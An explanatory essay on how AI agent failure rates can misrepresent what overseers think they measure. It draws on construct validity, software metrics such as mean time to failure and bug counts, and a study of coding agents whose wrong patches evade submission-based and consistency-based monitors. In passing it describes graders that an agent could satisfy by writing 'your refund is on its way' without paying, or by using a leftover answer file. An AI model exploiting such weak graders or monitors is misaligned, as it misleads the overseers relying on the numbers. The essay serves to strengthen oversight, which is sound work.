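# How failure metrics for AI agents come to measure something other than what their overseers think

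## How a definition of failure becomes a number

An AI agent is a computer program, today usually built around a large language model, that carries out a task by taking actions on its own, such as editing files, searching a database or issuing a refund. Its overseers are the people who decide what it may do, whether they operate, buy, evaluate or regulate it. Most of them cannot watch it work, so they rely on reported numbers. One of the simplest is the failure rate, the share of episodes that end in failure. An episode is one complete run of the agent on one task or customer request. Calculating the rate requires a grader, which can be code, a person or another language model, and a rule for the grader to apply.

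Suppose an agent works through 1,000 episodes in a month. The grader fails 60 of them, passes 740, and returns no verdict on the other 200, perhaps because a log went missing or the grading program crashed. The failure rate depends on how the analyst treats those 200.

| Treatment of the 200 ungraded episodes | Calculation | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as successes | 60 / 1,000 | 6% |
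| Drop them | 60 / 800 | 7.5% |
| Count them as failures | 260 / 1,000 | 26% |

The agent did the same things in all three rows, yet the highest figure is more than four times the lowest. With N episodes, f flagged failures and u ungraded episodes, the true rate lies between f/N and (f + u)/N. The width of that range is u/N, which is one minus the graded fraction (the share of episodes that received a verdict). Here the graded fraction is 80%, so the range is 20 percentage points wide. Dropping the ungraded episodes gives the right rate only if they failed at the same 7.5% as the graded ones. If half of the ungraded episodes failed, the true rate is 16%. There is often reason to suspect that ungraded episodes failed more often than graded ones, because whatever stops a grader from working (a crash, a corrupted file, an empty output) may also be a sign that the agent went wrong.

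### Four choices inside one percentage

Somebody has to decide which events count as failures. An agent that handles refund requests might send the money in violation of the shop's policy, or follow the policy and leave the customer without an answer. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), a study of customer-service grading, distinguishes whether the agent handled the task, whether it followed the policy, and whether its decision to commit to an action was right. It notes that earlier work treated different scores as interchangeable measures of a single "success". Software engineers also have to decide what counts as a failure before they can compute a mean time to failure, the average time a system runs before it fails.

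The number also depends on who or what detects the event, and on what the detector gets to look at. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) describes an audit of agents that operate ordinary software through the screen. Two language models served as judges and agreed on 92.7% of verdicts. When they judged the same episodes without the screenshots but with the rest of the record, one changed 12 verdicts and the other 13. They also caught fewer of the episodes that the benchmark's own grader had wrongly marked as failures. One judge caught 8 instead of 14, and the other caught 6 instead of 10.

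The range of 6% to 26% in the opening example is based on the assumption that the grader's verdicts are correct. If 5% of the 740 passes should have been failures, there are 37 more failures and the range becomes 9.7% to 29.7%.

Whoever calculates a failure rate also chooses which runs to count. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents can make programs run faster, is unusually open about this choice. It scores 768 runs, three for each of eight agents on each of 32 tasks. Another 414 runs went unscored, 341 of them because an outside service or the testing infrastructure failed, and replacement runs filled those slots. Timeouts and programs that ran out of memory counted as the agent's failures. The three runs were selected by when they finished and by their status, never by their scores. This matters because anyone who could pick among reruns after seeing the scores could lower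 almost any failure rate.

As for episodes without a verdict, practice varies:

- *InfraBench* (2026), a test of agents that manage computing infrastructure, gives a missing attempt a score of zero.
- *GameEngineBench* (2026), where agents write code for a networked game, counts crashes, missing results and timeouts as failures but reruns attempts lost to infrastructure faults.
- *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) reports that a network outage once turned into 109 "failed" units of work. The system now records such units as inconclusive.
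- *AGIBenchmark* (2026) has a rule for episodes that remain unscorable after a rerun: report a lower and an upper bound, setting them first to failure and then to success. None of its 1,080 episodes needed it, so the bounds coincide.

Public leaderboards face the same decision whenever their grading software returns nothing. A score of zero is harsh on an agent whose server went down, but it means no agent can gain by avoiding the grader. Of the treatments described here, only bounds show the reader how much the result depends on the choice. The bounds would often be close together. In *AgentTime* (2026), a study of whether agents can estimate their own running time, 1,911 of 1,991 runs have a score from the benchmark's grader, and 56 more score zero because they left nothing to grade. Counting the remaining 24 runs first as all failures and then as all successes gives bounds about 1.2 points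 apart.

### What the number stands for

A failure rate is meant to measure a property that overseers care about, such as how often the agent fails its users. Psychologists call such a property a construct. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes a construct as a theoretical quantity that nobody can measure directly, as they could a person's height. The rule that turns the construct into a count is its operational definition, such as "an episode is a failure if the customer contacts us again within seven days". An indicator is an easily observed signal that stands in for the construct, such as whether the run finished. A criterion is a better measure that takes more effort to obtain and is used to check the indicator. For the refund agent, the criterion could be the judgment of a specialist who reads the whole conversation and then looks at the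 customer's account.

*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955), the classic account of how these fit together, uses hunger as its example of an operational definition. An experimenter can define hunger as the time since an animal last ate, which is easy to record. But a theorist who thinks of hunger as a need of the tissues will reject this definition, because it ignores how much energy the animal has spent since then. The seven-day rule has a similar flaw. A customer who gives up and shops elsewhere never makes contact again, and so counts as a success.

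People first checked the thermometer against their own sense of hot and cold, and would have rejected it if the two had disagreed badly. The thermometer then proved so much more regular than touch that it replaced touch as the criterion. The judgments of specialists who review transcripts deserve a little suspicion too. In *GameEngineBench*, experts who independently judged the same 30 items initially agreed on 27 and settled the other three by discussion.

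### Repeatable and still wrong

Imagine a grader that passes the refund agent whenever its last message contains the words "your refund is on its way". Run this grader a hundred times over the same transcripts and it returns the same verdicts a hundred times. It also passes every episode in which the agent wrote the sentence and never sent the money. Its repeatability, the degree to which a measure gives the same result when applied again, is perfect. As a measure of whether customers got their refunds it may be worthless. (Psychometricians call repeatability "reliability", which invites confusion with the reliability of the agent.)

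In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) define repeatability as agreement between two attempts to measure the same thing by methods as similar as possible. Validity shows in agreement between attempts that use methods as different as possible. They place the two on a continuum. Running the phrase-matching grader twice is at the repeatability end, and comparing its verdicts with the company's bank records is close to the validity end.

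Real cases resemble the invented one. In *GAUGE* (2026), three people rated 150 conversations between agents and simulated customers, and their satisfaction ratings agreed well (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement). The correlation between those ratings and a check of whether the agent had done the task was −0.147, which is statistically hard to distinguish from zero. The agent had failed the task in 57.5% of the conversations that scored at least 5 out of 7 for satisfaction. The ratings may be an excellent measure of how a conversation feels to read, but it would be wrong to report them as a success rate.

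Grading by code can also measure the wrong thing. When the *GameEngineBench* researchers regraded all 1,210 submissions, every verdict stayed the same, which shows that the grading is repeatable but not that the tests check the right things. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) audited the tests in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks in which coding agents work at a command line. It found 28 tasks that needed repair, even though people had reviewed the tasks before release and had also tested them for exploits. One test required the agent to leave a database file unchanged down to the last byte, which the instructions didn't mention, so an agent that followed the instructions could fail every time.

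### Evidence that a score means what people take it to mean

Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the intended construct. The term came from an American Psychological Association committee that met between 1950 and 1954 to decide what researchers should investigate before publishing a test. Cronbach and Meehl, who both worked on the committee's recommendations, listed four kinds of validation (predictive, concurrent, content and construct) and argued that construct validation is unavoidable whenever no available criterion is fully adequate. An agent's failure rate almost never has a fully adequate criterion. Later writers regrouped the list, but the kinds of evidence carry over to agents fairly easily.

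*Content evidence* concerns how well the test episodes cover the work the agent will do. If 900 of the 1,000 episodes are password resets and the live service mostly handles billing disputes, the 7.5% mostly reflects a task the agent will seldom do. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) frames the question as whether an evaluation covers the full scope of the construct or just the part that is easy to measure.

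*Criterion evidence* comes from comparing the score with the better, more expensive measure. An overseer could draw 100 episodes at random, including some without a verdict, and have specialists grade them without seeing the grader's result. Cronbach and Meehl call this concurrent validity when both measurements are taken at about the same time.

*Predictive evidence* is criterion evidence in which the outcome is measured later. For example, it might show whether the failure rate in March's tests predicts April's reversed refunds. This is usually what an overseer most wants to know before a deployment, but it is hard to obtain because April's outcomes exist only for agents that were deployed.

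*Convergent evidence* is agreement among different measures of the same construct. Suppose one team computes failure rates from the state of the database after each episode, and another computes them from tickets that customers reopen. If both rates measure how often agents fail users, agents that do badly on one should do badly on the other.

*Discriminant evidence* is the absence of a strong relation between a score and things it is not supposed to measure. If a failure rate rises and falls with the length of the agent's messages, it probably reflects the grader's taste in prose. Less obviously, a score can also depend on the agent's speed. Buchanan and colleagues compared coding agents that used the same model, GPT 5.4, in different harnesses (the software that gives a model its tools). Their scores were 20 percentage points apart under the standard time limit, but the gap closed when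 the agents had more time. Much of the apparent difference in competence was therefore a difference in speed, which matters when an overseer needs results quickly but is misleading when the agent can run overnight.

Discriminant evidence is the kind people most often forget. Campbell and Fiske used it to re-examine a 1936 study of a "social intelligence" test. Three of the test's subtests correlated with one another at only .23 to .31, and generally more strongly with tests of mental alertness, so there was little sign that the test measured a separate ability. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, applied the same reasoning to 56 benchmarks and 53 language models. They ranked the models on every benchmark, grouped the benchmarks by the concept each is meant to measure, and correlated the rankings. Rankings on safety benchmarks for the same concept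 often agreed only weakly. Accuracy on BBQ, a question set meant to measure social bias, tracked reasoning benchmarks more closely than it tracked other bias benchmarks. It is often the only bias result in the reports that companies publish with new models.

A weak correlation between two tests of the same construct doesn't show what is wrong. Cronbach and Meehl had already pointed out that the fault may be in either test or in the idea of the construct. Desai and colleagues accept this. Two benchmarks for "reasoning", for example, might each be sound but measure different things under that name.

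Cronbach and Meehl's answer was to look at more than one relation at a time. A construct gets its meaning from the whole web of laws that connect it to other constructs and to things people can observe, and they called this web a nomological network. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) extends this requirement to tests of language models, where reasoning scores should go together with working memory scores if the theory connects the two. For an agent's failure rate, the network can be small. The rate should rise on harder tasks, and rise sharply if an engineer disables a tool the agent depends on. If disabling the tool doesn't change the rate, something is wrong with the measure. Cronbach and Meehl also noted that interventions like this are more informative than repeated measurement. Even after a long run of good results, they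 wrote, an interpretation is "at best adopted", never proved.

In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), Messick argued that all these kinds of evidence contribute to one judgement. On this view, validity is a property of the meaning people give to a score, so a test can't be called valid without specifying that meaning. Messick named two ways an assessment can go wrong. It can be too narrow and miss part of the construct, as with the 900 password resets, or something irrelevant can affect the scores by making the task harder or easier than it should be. The network outage behind the 109 "failed" units made the task harder, while an answer file left in the agent's working folder would make it easier.

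*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) keeps the kinds of validity separate instead of merging them, so that an evaluator can see which ones a particular claim needs. For an overseer, the dispute is mostly about classification, since the comparison with specialists' verdicts is worth making under either scheme.

### Valid for which decision?

Messick also distinguished interpreting a score from using it. Suppose the company has done its checks, and the agent really does fail on 7.5% of the test episodes. A manager now proposes that staff stop reviewing the agent's refunds. The manager needs evidence that the score means what it appears to mean, but that evidence is far from enough. The manager also needs to know whether live requests resemble the test episodes, what an unreviewed mistake costs compared with an hour of review, and how people will behave once the number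 matters. The team might, for example, start routing awkward customers elsewhere to keep the rate down.

The Terminal-Bench repairs show that scores can be accurate enough for one decision but not for another. After the audit, Buchanan and colleagues ran 19 agents on the old and new versions of the benchmark. The two rankings were almost identical (a rank correlation of 0.958), and no agent moved more than three places. The scores changed much more, with some agents gaining over ten percentage points and the two weakest scoring lower. The old benchmark was therefore good enough for choosing between a strong agent and a weak one, but anyone using it to decide how many human reviewers to hire for a given agent would have started from the wrong failure rate.

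Salaudeen and colleagues offer a working rule that a claim needs more evidence the further it goes beyond what was measured. They point out that the European Union's AI Act names benchmarks among the indicators for classifying models by systemic risk, which is far removed from what a list of graded answers measures. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) observes that even when people measure a quantity consistently and report it accurately, it may not support the comparison an evaluator wants to draw from it.

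Researchers disagree about whether "validity" should cover the consequences of using a score. Some object that including them overloads the concept. Messick replied that values had always been part of what scores mean, and that the wider view only makes them explicit. In Messick's account, bad consequences count against validity only if they come from a flaw in the measurement. Suppose a company withdraws its agent because of the 26% figure, and customers then wait longer. The longer waits are a matter of policy if 26% is correct, but they result from an invalid score if a broken logging system caused the 200 missing verdicts. I think an overseer should ask for evidence about the use of the score whether or not that evidence is classed under validity.

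### How often benchmark makers argue for validity

The best count comes from *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a systematic review of language model benchmarks. The review started with 46,114 articles from six leading machine learning and language processing conferences, covering 2018 to 2024 for three of them and 2020 to 2024 for the rest. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model screened those down to 522. Then 29 expert reviewers cut the list by hand to 445 articles that each presented a new or substantially changed benchmark. For every article, the reviewers answered a fixed set of questions about what its benchmark was meant to measure, which tasks and metric it used, and what support it gave for its claims.

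Of the articles reviewed, 78.2% defined what they measured, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, with many competing meanings or no clear one. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Exact matching against a stored answer was by far the most common scoring method, used at least in part by 81.3%. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and 53.4% offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to.

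If anything, that last figure is too high, because the reviewers accepted fairly light support, such as a suggestion that the design captured users' intentions better than earlier ones. More demanding comparisons were rarer, with 35.2% of articles comparing their benchmark with others for similar phenomena and 31.2% comparing it with a more realistic setting. The review has its own weaknesses. Two people independently read 46 articles, and their agreement was moderate (a kappa of .524). The screening model may have excluded some relevant articles. The corpus stops in 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, as well as failure rates on vendors' dashboards. Nobody has counted how often those dashboard figures come with an argument for validity, but it would be surprising if they did so more often than conference papers, whose referees can ask for one.

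### Mis-specified, inverted, redefined

A failure rate can misrepresent the property it stands for in several ways, which call for different checks. A metric is mis-specified when its rule counts the wrong events from the start. It is inverted when it can improve while the property gets worse. It is redefined when its rule, population or grading code changes but the name stays the same.

One metric can be all of these in turn. In the example of 1,000 episodes, the 200 without a verdict might be crashes that the agent caused. The agent would then have failed 260 times, but the company counts ungraded episodes as successes and reports 6%, so the metric is mis-specified. That might be tolerable if the rule missed the same share of failures every month, because the reported rate would still show the trend. But if the agent crashes 300 times the next month and the grader flags 40 failures among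 the other episodes, real failures rise from 260 to 340 while the reported rate falls from 6% to 4%. The metric is now inverted. Dropping the ungraded episodes would not have helped, because that rate also falls, from 7.5% to 5.7%. A manager who relaxes supervision because the reported rate fell is responding to an increase in crashes.

In the third month, an engineer notices that the code doesn't count crashes as failures and changes it so that it does. The agent behaves as before, but the figure still labelled "failure rate" on the dashboard rises from 4% to 34%. Although the new rule is better, anyone who compares the two months without knowing about the change will conclude that the agent got much worse. Buchanan and colleagues released their repaired tasks as Terminal-Bench 2.1, so readers can tell which scores belong to which rule, but company dashboards seldom carry a version number.

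## Mean time to failure and bug counts in software engineering

IEEE Standard 1061 (1998), which describes how to choose measures of software quality, exempts some metrics from validation. Other metrics must pass several tests before engineers rely on them. For example, a metric must correlate with the quality it stands for and separate good components from bad ones. Each test compares the metric with the quality itself, so engineers need a number for the quality before they can begin testing. The standard uses "direct" metrics, which supposedly depend on no other attribute, to provide that number. Engineers may assume that direct metrics are valid and check all others against them. The standard's example of a direct metric for reliability is mean time to failure.

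Kaner and Bond (2004), in *Software Engineering Metrics*, took that example apart one word at a time. Kaner had a doctorate in experimental psychology as well as 17 years in the software industry, and the paper puts the psychologists' question of construct validity to engineers. Few had asked it. A search of a large index of computing literature in June 2004 turned up only 109 references containing the phrase, and many of those mentioned it in passing or applied it to attitude surveys. (Standard 1061 has been inactive since 2020, but IEEE does this to any standard that goes ten years without a revision.)

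### Mean, time, to, failure

A professional secretary who knows a word processor well may rarely see it fail, while an occasional typist who uses it in odd ways sees it fail often. Suppose 50 people of each kind use the same program for three months.

| Users | Hours of use each | Failures each | Hours per failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 secretaries | 400 | 2 | 200 |
| 50 occasional typists | 20 | 4 | 5 |
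| All 100 | 210 on average | 3 on average | 70 |

Dividing 21,000 hours by 300 failures gives a combined figure of 70 hours, which matches neither group's experience. A typist who relies on it will meet failures 14 times as often as expected. Averaging the two groups' own figures gives 102.5 hours, which also matches neither group. If another 50 occasional typists buy the program, the combined figure falls from 70 hours to 44, even though the code is the same. Engineers call the way a group uses a product an operational profile, and mean time to failure depends on this profile as well as on the product.

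Mean time to failure also depends on whether it is measured in calendar time or time in use. Two weeks to failure means 140 minutes of use for someone who runs the program ten minutes a day, and 336 hours for someone who never turns it off. People who always work the same way also meet fewer new failures than people who keep trying new things. If a user carries on after a failure without restarting, the damage from it may make another failure more likely.

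"Mean time to failure" is also ambiguous because it can mean the time to the first failure or the time between failures. A program that fails early for every new user and then works well for years has a very short mean time to *first* failure but a very long mean time *between* failures.

Kaner and Bond's candidates for what counts as a "failure" range from a crash to an error message so insulting that the user gives up. Their best example is a word processor that Gutenberg Software published for the Apple II in 1981. Its commands were pairs of letters. LS made the program scroll by sentences and DL deleted a line, so some people who were scrolling by sentences typed DS to delete a sentence, but DS deleted the whole screen. There was no undo, and a screen could hold equations that had taken hours to lay out. The manual described the command and the program did what its designers intended,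 so this was not a failure if "failure" means a departure from the specification. Whether an AI agent fails when it follows a badly written refund policy to the letter also depends on the definition.

Mean time to failure is a direct metric in the narrow sense that it measures mean time to failure, but hardly anyone wants to know that for its own sake. Kaner and Bond make this point about the number of months a programmer spends on a project. Managers read that number as a sign of effort, difficulty or diligence, all of which depend on much besides time spent. Kaner and Bond conclude that every metric needs validation.

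### What a bug count leaves out

Companies have used the number of bugs (faults that people find and report) to judge testers, programmers, test methods and whole products. Kaner and Bond examine using this number to measure how good a tester is and whether a program is ready for release.

Bug counts are less objective than they sound because people decide which reports to include. They drop a report if they think it duplicates another, reflects a user's mistake or is too trivial, and two people may decide differently about the same report. Differences between counts are also hard to interpret. Testers who found 1,000 and 950 bugs are 50 apart, as are testers who found 51 and 1, but few managers would say that the two gaps represent the same difference in skill. The count also misses much of what testers do, such as coaching colleagues, building tools or researching a bug well enough to get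 it fixed. A careful tester assigned to a part of the program with no faults will report no bugs.

Once testers' bonuses depend on how many bugs they report, they have reason to run quick, shallow tests and avoid the slow ones that expose serious faults. Time spent helping a colleague lowers their own count. A manager can make a favourite tester look brilliant by assigning them the buggiest part of the program, and programmers who know about the bonuses start to dismiss bug reports as padding.

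To help decide when to release software, teams often plot the number of new bugs found each week and expect the curve to rise early and then fall. Kaner had seen clients' staff produce this curve deliberately. Early on, testers tested features they already knew were broken and reported every variant of the same fault. Later they reran old tests that the program had always passed. Programmers and project managers closed inconvenient reports as duplicates or distracted the testers with things like trips to the movies. At one company, staff wrote bugs on Post-it notes and kept them on a cubicle wall until the official count was low enough to add more. Some of these reports were lost when notes fell off overnight and the janitor swept them away.

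Erik Simmons used the curve more formally at Intel. He reported success in fitting a standard statistical curve, the Weibull distribution, to the dates of serious bug reports and using it to predict how long testing would last. The method assumes, among other things, that all bugs are equally easy to find and that repairs never introduce new ones. Simmons acknowledged that real projects often violate these assumptions but thought the method was robust enough to work anyway. Kaner and Bond reply that the assumptions are plainly false and that an invalid model predicts nothing. The National Academies likewise see limited predictive value in software reliability growth models, partly because repairs do add defects. Saying that an invalid model predicts nothing seems too strong, since a curve can forecast well for the wrong reasons as long as a team keeps working in the same way. The Post-it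 notes are a better objection, because if staff manage the bug count to match the curve, the forecast comes true whatever state the program is in.

### Distortion and dysfunction

Kaner and Bond take their account of side effects from Austin's *Measuring and Managing Performance in Organizations* (1996). A measurement system causes distortion when it gives people a reason to spend their time improving the figures instead of pursuing the organisation's goals. The system is dysfunctional when the distortion leads people to deliver less value than they would with no measurement.

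A tester who splits one fault into five reports distorts the count. If the bonus also makes that tester work harder, the company may still benefit overall. But if the whole team stops looking for deep faults and a serious one reaches customers, the company might have been better off without the count. Distortion is often visible in the records, but dysfunction is harder to establish because it involves a comparison with work that nobody measured. Dysfunction also differs from an inverted metric. In the earlier refund agent example, the reported failure rate fell as crashes increased, even though nobody had reacted to the number.

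Austin also separates measurement meant to motivate people from measurement meant only to inform. The same figure can serve either purpose, since a manager can use the figure for a late project to decide where to add staff or whose pay to raise. Unless people trust their managers unusually well, they will assume that any available number may one day count against them. Managers like to compare metrics to cockpit instruments, but Austin replies that the plane would need a crew of gremlins who work the controls, decide what the instruments show and worry about being replaced. A team that tunes an AI agent and answers for its failure rate is in much the same position as the gremlins.

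### Ten questions for a metric

Kaner and Bond suggest ten questions to ask about any metric. The table below groups them and applies them to the failure rate of an agent that handles refunds.

| What to settle | Kaner and Bond's questions | For the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| The decision | 1. What is the measure for? 2. How much does it cover? | Is the company deciding whether to stop reviewing refunds? In one shop or in all of them? |
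| The property | 3. What attribute do we want to know? 4. What is its natural scale? 5. How much does it vary by itself? | How often do customers fail to get what they are owed? Is one lost refund of $500 as bad as ten of $50? Does the week after a holiday look different? |
| The instrument | 6. What is the metric, and what takes the reading? 7. What is the metric's scale? 8. How much do readings vary? | Which grader applies which rule? Does twice the rate mean twice the harm? Does a second grading change any verdicts? |
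| The link between them | 9. How does the metric relate to the attribute? 10. What side effects can we foresee? | If 20% more customers went without their money, how much would the rate rise? What might staff do to lower it? |

The answers need more support as the stakes and the scope grow. A rough count that a programmer keeps privately to learn from past mistakes needs little validation compared with a figure that goes to a regulator. A figure that covers a whole company over ten years can go wrong in more ways than one that covers a single team. Question 9 is about construct validity, and engineers could skip it by relying on the standard's idea of a direct metric.

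### When a simple trend is enough

Many practitioners would find these concerns excessive. The consultant Tom DeMarco wrote in 1995 that the defect count was the one metric worth collecting "now and forever". *An Appropriate Use of Metrics* (2013), an essay on the software developer Martin Fowler's site, argues that metrics are often misused but not bad in themselves, and recommends watching trends instead of absolute numbers. Watching trends is reasonable as long as the count misses about the same share of bugs every month.

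A falling bug count is evidence that software is becoming more reliable only if the counting rule, the amount of testing and the kind of use stay about the same. Some of the test managers Kaner and Bond describe respond to a falling count by trying new techniques and looking in neglected places. They have reason to believe the fall only if these searches also find few bugs. The people counting must also have nothing to gain from the result. DeMarco praised defect counts, and a year later he co-wrote a foreword to Austin's book warning that almost anything a manager measures will show some dysfunction. The two positions are compatible if the count isn't used to decide pay or promotions.

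A trend also needs enough events to be reliable. *An Appropriate Use of Metrics* advises shorter tracking periods, which help a team react quickly but contain fewer events, so chance accounts for more of the change from one period to the next.

### Mean time to recovery

Companies that run online services often report mean time to recovery (MTTR), the average time it takes to end an outage. According to Nash's *Comparing Apples and Volkswagens*, the measure came from factories, where the same parts break in familiar ways and take a predictable time to fix. Nash runs a database of more than 10,000 public incident reports from about 600 organisations. People disagree about when an outage began and ended, and the durations are badly skewed, with many short incidents and a few very long ones.

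Companies nevertheless use the average to judge whether a new tool or process has helped. In *Incident Metrics in SRE*, a report for Google, Davidovič tested this use by simulation and found such averages "poorly suited for decision making or trend analysis". Nash describes a similar simulation, which compares real incident durations with durations 10% shorter. The average should have fallen by 10%, but in many runs it rose, and in many others it fell by far more.

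Benninghoff (2025), in *Measuring Incident Duration*, used simulated data to estimate how many incidents a company would need to detect a change in how long they last. Half the simulated incidents end within about 70 minutes, but the long ones pull the mean up to about 153 minutes. Benninghoff therefore used the geometric mean, which extreme values affect less. With 100 incidents before a 10% improvement and 100 after, a statistical test detected the improvement 9% of the time. Detecting it 96% of the time took 4,000 incidents on each side, or 80 years of data for a company with 100 incidents a year. When the improvement was 50%, 100 incidents on each side were enough. Benninghoff concludes that companies should drop the ordinary mean but keep recording durations, which help to spot large changes and compare many organisations.

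GitLab's *Incident Metrics* still sets a target of under 30 minutes for MTTR, and a second target of having more than 80% of serious incidents under control within 30 minutes. One very long incident changes this share much less than it changes the mean. If 19 incidents last 20 minutes each and one lasts ten hours, the mean is 49 minutes and misses its target, while the share is 95% and meets its own.

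DORA, a research programme on how organisations deliver software, helped make mean time to recovery an industry benchmark, but later changed the definition. *A history of DORA's software delivery metrics* (Harvey, 2026) recounts that the old definition mixed failures caused by a team's own software changes with failures caused by events such as a data centre outage. In 2023 DORA restricted the measure to failures caused by the team's changes and renamed it "failed deployment recovery time". The new name makes it easier for readers to see that they shouldn't treat the old and new figures as one series.

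### Several indicators instead of one

Tempero and Ralph (2026) argue in *Making Software Metrics Useful* that developers still seldom use metrics to make decisions about code, because researchers keep looking for the single best one. Their example is cyclomatic complexity, which counts the independent paths through a piece of code. It is easy to find two functions where the one with more paths looks simpler, so the count doesn't measure complexity as such. The representation condition requires a valid metric to put things in the same order as a direct comparison would.

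The path count does correlate with complexity, however, so Tempero and Ralph would keep it as one indicator among several and combine them statistically, as psychologists do with the questions in a personality test. They expect anyone who proposes a new metric to do four things:

- name the construct, and separately state what the metric actually counts;
- show that the metric meets the representation condition for the thing it counts;
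- explain why it should track the construct;
- supply convergent and discriminant evidence that it does.

Kaner and Bond also wanted several measures, but they relied more on judgement. A manager would read a sample of a tester's bug reports, try to reproduce the bugs and rate the work. They knew of nobody who had fully put this into practice. The statistical approach is easier to scale, but it favours indicators that rise and fall together. In its first study, in 2014, DORA found that the share of software changes that caused failures did not correlate well enough with the other measures, so it left that share out of that year's definition of performance. DORA brought it back in 2015. For an overseer, the indicator that doesn't correlate with the others may be the most important one, since an agent that seldom fails can still do great damage when it does.

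### What does not carry over to AI agents

In software engineering, a system's reliability is the chance that it will work without failing for a stated time under stated conditions. In an appendix to *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) explain why this definition does not transfer directly to agents built on language models. It presupposes an agreed notion of failure, a known operational profile and a bounded set of operating conditions, all of which they consider ill-defined for such agents. An agent may reach the right result by an unsafe route, or produce something that looks acceptable but breaks an unstated rule. It may encounter web pages, tools and requests that nobody listed in advance. Its behaviour varies from run to run, and the software, data and users around it keep changing.

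The classical formula assumes that every request carries the same risk of failure and that one failure doesn't affect the next. Under those assumptions, if an agent fails on 7.5% of requests, its chance of handling 20 in a row without failing is 0.925 to the power of 20, or about 21%. But if most of the failures are in billing disputes, the agent will almost certainly handle 20 password resets without failing, and it will almost certainly fail on at least one of 20 disputes.

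Kaner and Bond found similar trouble with a word processor, so the difference is partly one of degree. Rabanser and colleagues want to keep the classical ideas. They point out that software reliability engineering began with counting defects and developed its formal models later, and they offer their own measures of agent behaviour as a first step. A company can make a narrow claim of the classical kind about one version of its refund agent, provided it lists what counts as a failure and says which requests it sampled. The claim stops applying when the vendor updates the model or customers begin asking for something else.

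## Coding agents judged by whether they submit a patch

When a coding agent stops work on a bug, its overseer can see at once whether it has submitted a patch (a proposed change to the code). Finding out whether the patch fixes the bug takes longer, because somebody has to test or read the code. Counting every run that ends in a patch as a success saves that time but can be misleading. Mehta (2026) measured how misleading it can be in *Confident and Wrong*.

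### Four models, two rankings

Mehta gave four models the same 50 bugs from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real bug reports. Ten bugs came from each of five open-source Python projects. Each model attempted every bug five times, always with the same simple harness, a fresh copy of the code and a limit of 250 steps. The submit rate is the share of a model's 250 runs that ended with a non-empty patch. The resolve rate, which Mehta uses as the criterion, is the share whose patch passed the project's tests.

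| Model | Submit rate | Rank | Resolve rate | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% | 1 | 44% | 3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99% | 2 | 18% | 4 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 97% | 3 | 65% | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70% | 4 | 50% | 2 |

GPT-5 submitted a patch in every run, but 56% of its patches failed the tests. An overseer who judged agents by how often they submit a patch would record a 0% failure rate for GPT-5 and choose it over Gemini, which fixed more bugs.

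Mehta stresses that GPT-5 ranks above Gemini on submission rate but below it on resolve rate, but 50 bugs are too few to be sure of this reversal. The 95% intervals for the resolve rate are 36% to 52% for GPT-5 and 42% to 56% for Gemini, so GPT-5 might have come out ahead on another set of bugs. The comparison between Llama 4 and Gemini is stronger evidence that the two measures can rank agents differently. Llama 4 submitted far more often, Gemini resolved far more bugs, and the intervals don't overlap on either measure.

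In all five runs on one bug, Gemini repeated the same search commands until it reached the step limit. Mehta calls such failures honest. The overseer can at least tell from the missing patch that the agent failed. The patches Gemini did submit passed the tests just over 70% of the time, compared with 67% for Claude and 44% for GPT-5.

Developers have since released stronger models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, so these percentages are a poor guide to how today's agents perform. The finding about the metric still applies, because a submit rate counts wrong and right patches equally, whichever model wrote them.

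### Silent semantic failure

On 19 of the 50 bugs, GPT-5 submitted a patch in all five runs and none of the patches passed. The same happened on 33 bugs for Llama 4, seven for Claude and four for Gemini. Mehta calls this pattern silent semantic failure. It is silent because nothing crashes and no patch is missing, and semantic because the patch is well-formed code that does the wrong thing.

Mehta turns these counts into a silent semantic failure rate (SSFR):

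SSFR = (5 × number of bugs with five submissions and no correct patch) / (number of unresolved runs)

GPT-5 resolved the bug in 111 of its 250 runs and left it unresolved in the other 139. Its 19 silently failed bugs, at five runs each, account for 95 of those 139, so its SSFR is 68%. The rate is 80% for Llama 4, 40% for Claude and 16% for Gemini.

Mehta reads the SSFR as the share of failures that a monitor of submissions can't detect. For GPT-5, the SSFR understates that share. GPT-5 submitted a patch in every run, so the monitor missed all 139 failures, but the numerator includes only the 95 on bugs that GPT-5 never solved in five attempts. The other 44 failures were on bugs that it solved at least once.

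An overseer without tests might run the agent several times and treat disagreement between the runs as a warning. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), a companion paper by Mehta, proposes consistency as a signal of uncertainty. The signal is useful when an agent that is likely to be wrong also varies from run to run. In a silent semantic failure, however, all five runs end the same way and the patches tend to be alike, so a monitor that checks for agreement would not raise an alarm. GPT-5's wrong patches for the same bug had an average textual overlap of 0.27, compared with 0.01 for patches to unrelated bugs. For the other models, the overlap among wrong patches ranged from 0.18 (Claude) to 0.39 (Gemini).

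Mehta calls the wrong patches nearly identical, which overstates their measured similarity. Two patches for the same bug usually change the same part of the same program, so they will share more text than patches for different programs, even if the agent made unrelated mistakes. Over all 50 bugs, GPT-5's patches for the same bug had an average similarity of 0.29. If that figure uses the same measure as the one for wrong patches, GPT-5's wrong patches resembled one another about as much as its patches generally did. That would still be a problem for the overseer, who couldn't use agreement between patches to tell right ones from wrong ones.

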